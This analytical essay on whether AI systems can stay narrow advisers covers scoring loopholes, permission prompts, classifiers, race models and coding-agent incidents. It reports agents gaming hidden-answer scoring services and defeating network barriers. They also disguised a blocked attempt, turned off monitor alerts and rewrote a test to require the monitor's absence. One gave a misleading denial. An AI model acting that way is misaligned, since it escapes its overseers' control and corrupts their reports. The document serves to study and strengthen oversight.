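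*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, describes a system that returns a program to its database only if the program is correct and ranks near the top. This works as long as the evaluator tests correctness accurately. The gap in the positivity check is in its test of correctness, so stricter ranking doesn't close it.

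Tallinn anticipated part of this problem on 17 May 2011, when he wrote that a powerful optimiser is safe only if it stops at a good enough result, instead of pursuing the maximum, and has little contact with its surroundings. He added that maximisers are easier to build. AlphaEvolve maximises its scores by convention. An engineer could stop its search once a routine was 20% faster. This would reduce the chance of it finding loopholes, but the engineer would give up any further improvement.

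Writing a good score takes skill and sometimes a long time. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They understood much of what they wanted only after seeing early results. Bounded use requires people to fix the test in advance, but for a new kind of problem they may not yet know what to test.

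### A fixed test for each new model

Anthropic uses the same arrangement to measure its models. At each release, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

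If the original code took 100 minutes, the 2025 model would have cut that to about 33 minutes and the 2026 model to just under 2. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. Google's engineers, for example, had already optimised Gemini's training code, and AlphaEvolve saved 1%.

The comparison between models is more informative than the factor of 52 because it shows that Claude became much better at the task in a year without a wider assignment or new permissions. This supports Karnofsky's belief that developers could get a lot from a capable system while keeping its work narrow. It also means people must write better checks every year, because a model that is better at finding real speedups is probably better at finding false ones.

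### Agents that design their own experiments

People can also fix the score and leave the method open. Anthropic did this in its weak-supervision experiment of April 2026, in which agents closed 97% of the gap and two researchers 23%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, define the performance gap recovered as

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method being tested. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the strong model would have reached 64.6% accuracy with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with the agents' best method.

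Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and let them share findings on a forum. Each agent decided when to propose an idea, train a model or analyse the data, but the researchers limited what it could reach. They removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote service that returned a score. They also kept the important logs outside, where the agents couldn't delete them by accident. Unlike written instructions, these barriers don't depend on the agent complying.

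The agents still found shortcuts. In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them label the data without using the weak model. In a coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models' solutions tended to be right. They also reran methods with different random starting values and selected the luckiest results. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

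A service that returns exact scores can reveal the answers it is meant to protect. If an agent changes one yes-or-no prediction and the score rises, the new prediction was right. With unlimited submissions, the agent could in principle recover every hidden answer this way.

The best method also had limited use elsewhere. It worked on the mathematics and coding data, but another promising method worked only on the mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one simple way of extracting a signal from the larger model, and suspect that the signal was too weak. According to Anthropic's summary, the original experiments used models of half a billion and four billion parameters. The 97% is therefore a result for one score and one pair of small models,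 and is much weaker evidence that agents can solve the general problem.

In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach by having Claude train models to do better on benchmarks that test for failures such as deception and flattery. Flaws in the scoring matter more here than in a speed test, because a method that taught a model to pass the deception benchmark without making it honest would make the deception harder to notice.

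### Whether an adviser stays an adviser

Developers chose all of these limits and can remove them. Tallinn's "master" program, which carries out an adviser's advice in a loop, would be enough to do this. For a coding system, the program would prompt the model for a command, run it, add the result to the prompt and repeat. Coding agents work essentially this way.

Karnofsky replied in 2011 that connecting a car to Google Maps as its driver was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The equivalent step in programming, running the system in a loop, turned out to be both easy and tempting. A better reply would be that a loop lets a system keep working but gives it no authority. AlphaEvolve, for example, runs in a loop but can't install a new scheduling rule in Google's data centres unless someone gives it that access. This reply makes safety depend entirely on the people who grant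 access, and adding a permission is as easy for them as adding the loop was.

Yudkowsky attacked the idea of an adviser more directly in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification, and that it hides hard problems. One is that people often can't check the suggestion. If a machine suggests a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring explanations that people understand doesn't remove the problem, because if a system is optimizing for the user's agreement, a misleading explanation may work best.

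Yudkowsky also pointed out that producing a suggestion can involve a lot of activity. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics, new programs and a cluster of machines to solve any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that could do better would have to write and run its own code before it could suggest anything. AlphaEvolve works this way and may run thousands of programs before it reports one.

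The objection that reporting an answer is only the last step of a system's work is correct, but code is easier to check than a protein. Engineers can run the code on an isolated machine, compare its output with that of the old version, and sometimes prove that the two versions are equivalent. The system can also do the work behind its suggestion on that machine. The objection still fully applies to code whose purpose nobody can state precisely enough to test.

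Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers who restrict their systems to giving advice would lose to competitors who don't. A system that acts without waiting for people is faster and therefore worth more. He also expected it to be more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem.

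The April 2026 study supports Gwern's point about method. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues found that agents often performed worse when people prescribed their workflows. But some human restrictions helped. Giving each agent a different research direction at the start made the whole group faster and raised its final score, because undirected agents soon converged on the same few ideas. The agents also had broad freedom over their experiments but no authority over Anthropic's products, which suggests that a developer can accept Gwern's point about intelligence and still keep the system behind a barrier. His point about speed is harder to answer, because somebody has to check whatever crosses the barrier, and the agents may produce it faster than people can check it.

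In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could progress rapidly without a self-improving agent. He described AI research as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One might propose model designs, another prepare data and another run tests. Together they could improve AI technology very quickly, including themselves, without any of them pursuing improvement as a goal of its own. AlphaEvolve is a small example. It sped up the training of the Gemini models it depends on because an engineer asked for a faster matrix multiplication.

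The obvious objection is that AI companies use general agents rather than a collection of specialists. These agents can take on most programming tasks and hand work to one another. Drexler can reply that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow assignment, as Claude does in the training-code test, but this doesn't address the problem of agents handing over work. If each service passes its results to the next without a person in between, the chain as a whole can do something that nobody specified or reviewed, even when every assignment is narrow.

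Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, proposed a more radical restriction with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. They want such a system to help with research and also to act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple rule would block the action if

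P(harm | action, data) > t

where t is a threshold that people choose.

Tallinn's loop would turn a Scientist AI into an agent as easily as it would any other adviser. Bengio and his colleagues can answer that the guardrail is meant to make agents safer, not to prevent people from building them. A harder problem is that the guardrail's probability estimates would have to be very accurate. If the threshold t were one in a million, and each of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026 had a probability of harm just below it, the expected number of harmful decisions would still be about 1,000. Most actions would presumably fall far below the threshold, but the guardrail would have to distinguish extremely small probabilities reliably, even for actions unlike any in its data.

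The leading companies adopted agents as soon as agents were useful, as critics of narrow systems had predicted. Narrow systems can still produce valuable work, as their defenders argued, at least where people can write a good test. The case for keeping a system narrow is therefore weakest for work that is hard to score, which includes many of the decisions in AI research.

### When the answer is a program

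A program carries out its own steps once someone starts it, usually too fast for anyone to follow, whereas a driver following a route on a map can turn back at any junction. Approving a program means approving whatever it will do with every input it receives. Safety therefore depends heavily on the check made before the program is used, and the available checks differ greatly in strength.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which makes it one of the strongest kinds of check. Google required this kind of verification for AlphaEvolve's circuit change, to show that the new circuit did the same job as the old one. The precaution was worth the effort because nobody can patch a circuit after the chip is made. Verification also lets engineers accept designs that they don't find natural. In 2025 Google DeepMind praised AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for being readable and predictable,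 but a year later its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next chips. Engineers who no longer rely on their own reading of a design depend on the verification being correct.

Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. Engineers work around this by restricting themselves to programs they can analyse, but even then a slightly harder problem can be too hard for their tools. Georgiev and colleagues used other AI systems to prove that one of AlphaEvolve's geometric constructions was correct and to put the proof into a form a computer could check. When they moved the problem from three dimensions to four, the proof became too difficult for the automatic checker, and they had to check it by hand.

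Developers test most software instead of proving it correct. If a program passes n independent tests that resemble its real use, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand successful tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. Testing also requires running the program, so it protects people only if the test machine is isolated.

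That calculation assumes that nobody chose the program for its performance on those tests, which is exactly how a scored search chooses. Suppose a faulty program has a probability q of passing a flawed test, and the search tries N independent faulty programs. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a thousand, a single faulty proposal almost never gets through. After 1,000 proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. If the fault also raises the score, the search will keep that program and build on it. A test that is good enough for a colleague's occasional proposal can be useless against a system that makes thousands. Engineers can hold back a second set of tests and run them only once, at the end. But these tests lose their value if the search also receives their scores, as the agents in the April study did.

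Developers can also limit the damage a program could do after they approve it. They can try a new scheduling rule on a few machines, compare it with the old one and switch back if it performs badly. This makes imperfect tests acceptable for many programs, if failures are visible and reversible.

Some programs depend heavily on components that a reviewer can't read. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write code that calls language models as it runs, and reading that code doesn't show how the models will answer. The problem is greater with training code, because its output is a new model. When a change only makes the same calculation faster, engineers can compare the old and new results, and Karnofsky's improvement loops can be clearly safe. But a change to the training data or method is meant to produce a different model. The code may do exactly what its reviewer expects and still produce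 a model with a serious flaw, which the developer can find only by examining the model itself.

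## Why limits loosen under workload and competition

A company that requires a person to approve every change an agent makes may still check very little if its agents produce more than its people can read. Karnofsky's 2011 prediction concerned the uses developers would permit. He didn't discuss how they would keep checking the system's work as its output grew, and he didn't think competition between developers was very relevant.

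### An eighth of the time per line

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, so the same reviewers working the same hours could give each line only an eighth of the time. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours a day on 400 lines of colleagues' code, or 18 seconds a line. With eight times the code, the reviewer would have 2.25 seconds for each of 3,200 lines. Reviewing them all at 18 seconds a line would take 16 hours a day.

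Engineers who no longer write code have more time to review it, so the real drop in review time per line is probably smaller. But someone who used to write for five hours and review for two would still have less than half the earlier time per line, even if they now reviewed for all seven. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew larger and their number rose faster than the number of reviewers, which implies that each reviewer faced roughly 3.6 times as many lines.

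Better code would need less review. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. But code as good as a person's has about as many bugs per line, so eight times as much code has about eight times as many bugs.

Anthropic's main response is its automated Claude reviewer. If it stops a third of the bugs that would otherwise slip through, as in the company's test on past incidents, and people still catch the same share as before, then with eight times as much code, about 5.3 times as many bugs would get through. To keep that number from rising, Claude would have to write code with less than a fifth as many bugs per line as before. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time that the tool is meant to save.

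### How approval becomes a habit

Besides reviewing finished code, users can check a coding agent through permission prompts, which ask for approval before the agent runs a command. In early 2026 Claude Code asked about each action by default, but users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

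The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users seem to have become more trusting, or more ambitious, with systems they already had.

Anthropic doesn't regard this as neglect. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise actions that people can undo, but it depends on somebody watching. People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67%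 in the most complex.

Permission prompts do little good if people approve them automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since 97% of the requests may be harmless, so Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

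Anthropic ran the same commands past "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The overlap between the two checks follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tired human to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little reason to care. Engineers protecting their own company's systems would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious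 harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People who choose auto mode may do different work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. For those sessions, the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

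Within about six months, the most common limit on a coding agent changed from approval by a person to approval by a program called a classifier. On Anthropic's evidence, this made ordinary use safer. But a flaw in the classifier affects every user at once, whereas people reviewing actions individually make different mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to get past the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate for normal work, but the actions of a capable agent with a reason to look for gaps might resemble those attacks more than normal work.

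People still consider some decisions carefully. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Many plan rejections must be about preference rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A developer with limited human attention would do better to focus it on a few plans and irreversible steps than on hundreds of commands.

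### When another hour of review stops paying

Even a careful company won't review code forever. It should stop when the last hour of review costs as much as the expected damage that it prevents:

w = −D′(h)

Here w is a reviewer's hourly cost, h is the hours spent on a change, and D(h) is the expected damage from faults that remain after h hours. The minus sign is there because D falls as h rises.

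Suppose a change has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would do $1 million of damage, so the expected damage before any review is $10,000. Suppose also that each hour of review halves the expected damage. At $640 an hour, the rough cost of an Anthropic employee's time, the company should review the change for 3.4 hours and accept the remaining $920 of expected damage.

This is the right amount only if the company pays for all the damage. If it bears a share b, it will stop when

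w = −b × D′(h)

A company that bears a quarter of the damage will review for two hours less than one that bears all of it, and will leave four times as much expected damage, most of which falls on other people. This happens when its managers count only the company's own losses, even if nobody there is reckless.

Competition raises the cost of review. When a rival is close, an hour spent waiting for review costs the developer more than the reviewer's pay, because it also delays the next model. If the delay makes that hour four times as expensive, it has the same effect on review as if the developer bore only a quarter of the damage.

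| Situation | Hours of review | Expected damage left |
|---|---|---|
| Company bears all the damage | 3.4 | $920 |
| Company bears a quarter | 1.4 | $3,700 |
| An hour costs four times as much | 1.4 | $3,700 |
| Both | 0 | $10,000 |

When both apply, human review of this change no longer pays at all.

The formula also suggests that automated review may improve safety less than one would hope. If a program removes a third of the faults at almost no cost, the expected damage before human review drops to about $6,700. The company that bears all the damage then cuts its own review by 35 minutes, which brings expected damage back to the same $920 as before. The safety gain cancels exactly because the formula assumes that each hour of review halves the damage, but managers commonly use part of a safety improvement to go faster. If the company also merges eight times as many changes, the total expected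 damage is eight times as large.

For the most serious harms, b could be very small, because an AI catastrophe would hurt billions of people who have no stake in the company that caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that the problem remains even if we count only the losses to AI companies. In its model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's prospects, but each lab considers only its own loss. With three equal labs, each ignores two-thirds of the hazard its speed adds for the group.

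### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of competition between AI developers. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

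A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two sides balance when

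s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams choose 20%. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% although nobody has become less competent or more hostile. Each team simply has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by gambling. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five falls to 60%.

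Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity set to 1.

| Teams | What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 80% | 60% |
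| 5 | Its own capability | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the lead Δ, the gap between the best team and the next. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader is secure only if overtaking is no better than accepting defeat, so the highest safety it can afford is

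s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival can afford a safety level of only 20%. A leader that is a full point ahead can take every precaution.

The owner Karnofsky imagined in June 2011, with a week to spare, was that comfortable leader. Such an owner would also be careful in the race model, but much of the care comes from having a lead. In May, Karnofsky had written that switching on such a system a day before anyone else would be "a decisive advantage". If a day is decisive, an owner who is already ahead does not need to rush, but teams that are still level have a very strong reason to cut corners. Tallinn's AGI is unfinished, so it belongs to the earlier period, when nobody has won yet.

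In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, knows exactly how much risk it is taking and learns nothing from small failures. Real developers set limits on their agents week by week and can tighten them after an accident. Precautions don't always slow development either, since they can stop an agent from breaking the training cluster and delaying everyone. The percentages are therefore illustrative, but the link between safety and the size of the lead doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

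Its advice about information is the least secure part. Teams that can't see each other also can't check whether the others are keeping a promise to slow down. Gan cites a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Developers often use their most capable systems internally before any rival sees them, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds that delay into another race model. Where no agreement is possible, teams may be less tempted to gamble if they don't know each other's capabilities, but an agreement requires them to share that information.

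*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead both to accept the moratorium. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the role that enmity played in the older model. A country that expects to live tolerably well if the other wins has little reason to risk a disaster to prevent it.

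### Anthropic's pledge and the calls to slow down

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

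That condition closely resembles the formula s = Δ/e, in which a developer takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead. If all the leading companies adopted the condition, none would pause while they were level, which is when risk is highest in the race model.

In June, Anthropic argued against pausing alone in *When AI builds itself*. It said that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic thanks Karnofsky, among others, for feedback on the essay.

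This reasoning is sound if the company that takes the lead really is less careful. But every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, and they can't all be right. A promise that applies only when competitors also stop gives the public much less assurance than the old one did, because nobody has yet built a way to verify that they have stopped. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. A credible pause would also need agreed rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

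Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much coordination might help. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If the labs kept racing but each raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to 54%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and much of the benefit is lost.

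Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts or evidence that labs do race that fast. The model shows what would follow if they did, and if safety researchers learned enough in the extra months from a slower pace to make them worthwhile. Without that learning, a slower pace would bring no benefit and could add risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

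In September 2026, calls for a coordinated slowdown came from inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and that he wanted the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory. Pachocki also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Every competitor can use this argument to keep going, and Kahn called it circular because the defence against powerful AI would be more powerful AI.

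Amodei, who had taken part in the 2011 phone call, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) a few days later. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies thus firmly promised to take the step that slows them least. An evaluator can report that a company has loosened its limits, but the company still gains as much as before from going faster.

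### What pushes companies to tighten limits

Companies do bear all the harm from some failures. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic would have borne almost all of that damage, so b was close to 1 and the company needed no outside pressure to prevent it. Developers would probably keep their tightest limits around their own clusters, model weights and source code, and set looser ones where an agent's mistakes would mainly hurt outsiders.

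An accident that harms outsiders can still become expensive for a company once they find out about it. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kahn reports that OpenAI added internal security restrictions after early evidence of a later model's hacking ability. After such failures, a company thinks damage is more likely and expects to pay more of the bill itself. But companies tighten limits for this reason only after an accident or a warning, and they may loosen them again if nothing else goes wrong for a while.

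Customers create pressure both to keep limits and to loosen them. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review it, and let administrators switch it off. It also advertised that business users in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A strict limit may therefore protect less than a milder one if people find it intolerable and switch it off.

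The programmers and researchers AI companies compete to hire also have some power. An employer that would struggle to replace them has a reason to listen when they object to a risk, and Pachocki's essay shows that senior staff are willing to object in public. They have less influence when they own a lot of company stock or believe that a worse developer would win if theirs slowed down.

Liability raises b directly, because a company that must compensate the people it harms has to count their losses as its own. It works best for moderate damage. No company can pay out more than it owns, so even perfect liability law leaves b well below 1 for a catastrophe. Liability also depends on victims being able to find out which system harmed them and how.

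All of these pressures depend on someone outside the company noticing a problem, unless the company itself suffers the damage. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that internal use therefore deserves more attention than it gets. When a public product misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and competitors take advantage. A system that only employees use produces none of these signals, and companies often give it fewer safeguards and more access. Some developers internally use "helpful-only" versions, which they train to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal use removes outside accountability entirely, which goes a little too far, since the Hugging Face attack became public when its victim noticed and disclosed it. But if an agent stays inside the company and writes a subtly flawed training program, there is no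 outside victim to report it.

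## What coding agents did outside their limits, and how companies responded

When a coding agent causes trouble, it may have misunderstood the task, exceeded its permissions, cheated on the measure of success or deliberately done harm. News reports often do not distinguish between these failures, although they need different remedies.

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | While working as a programmer | In tests and experiments |
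|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Tries to do the task as instructed and gets it wrong | Common | Common |
| Scope violation | Acts beyond its instructions or permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming the measure of success | Earns a good score or report without doing what people wanted | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate sabotage | Knowingly damages or weakens the work | No publicly confirmed case | Yes |

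A single event can fit several rows. Investigators can usually reconstruct what an agent did from logs, but logs are much less useful for working out why it did it, which is what distinguishes sabotage from a mistake. Better models and more tests reduce mistakes, and barriers stop many scope violations. Sabotage is harder to guard against because the agent may target the tests and barriers themselves.

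### A contest entry that became public

In 2026 OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a general-purpose model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what else the model did before the company suspended access.

In one internal evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its entry. Earlier models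 had given up at the same barriers.

This was a test, not a job an engineer needed done, but improving the code that trains a language model is the kind of programming Tallinn had in mind. The two sets of instructions conflicted, so following the wrong one could have been an ordinary mistake. Spending an hour defeating a barrier is a scope violation, because the barrier showed that the model had no permission to go further. Earlier models had a clean record because they lacked persistence, so OpenAI could not have relied on that record to predict what a more persistent model would do.

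OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leak did little harm because the secret was a training trick for a very small model. If an agent published a more valuable method, its developer could not undo the leak either.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. An automatic check blocked the attempt, and the model disguised its next one. It described this openly to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable in a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole.

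OpenAI built new tests from these failures. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this one to retain them. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. When the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. In one of these, the model tried to get into other employees' computers without a good reason. In another, it responded to some stuck processes with a command that would have stopped everything it could on that machine, but the command timed out.

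Replaying known failures probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because engineers designed them with those failures in mind. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access, which is better evidence but covers a short period.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI also runs a "misalignment monitor", which checks its agents' actions and alerts people when an agent departs from what the company intended. On 20 October 2026 it disclosed that agents had weakened this monitoring on 3 and 6 October. Both agents were doing routine engineering, so these cases are the most relevant to the 2011 dispute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a detailed account.

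In the first case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' Slack feedback into test tasks, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. Later, the monitor in the agent's pipeline stalled. By the time the agent got to repairing it, the conversation had run for another 82 messages, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report. The agent first reasoned that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the subagent turn the alerts off. The monitor kept recording its findings but alerted no one. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

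Three days later, a developer asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of another program into the developer's own code. Another agent had instructed Astra never to disable the monitor, but the program being copied had none. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it changed the instruction to require monitoring only "as appropriate" to the original program, and both agents then treated this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that required a monitor with one that required its absence. Astra reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* quotes Astra's reply when the developer asked whether it had removed one: "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it."

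Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post that Astra had "lied", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites The Verge. A lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and the word "enabled" leaves some doubt about how the agent was representing what it had done. Either way, the developer asked a direct question and got an answer that OpenAI calls false.

Both cases are scope violations. Simple misreading doesn't explain them well, because both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. There is also no public evidence of sabotage. Neither agent is known to have taken advantage of the weakened safeguards to do anything else, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that no outside website or service was harmed.

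ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not yet found a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The company thinks it could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but is also investigating whether its models tend to evade this kind of monitoring and then look for reasons to justify it. It plans to use pairs of matched tests to tell these explanations apart. For example, it could give an agent the same copying job twice, with a safety monitor missing the first time and a harmless logging tool missing the second. If the agent drops both equally often, it is probably following the original program too literally, but if it drops the monitor more often, there is reason to suspect evasion. OpenAI will also rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

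The Astra case also shows a weakness in delegation, because a firm prohibition became a matter of judgement when one agent passed it to another. If each handover preserved a restriction 99% of the time, the restriction would still be intact after fifty handovers only about 60% of the time. OpenAI had already seen several related cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the workload.

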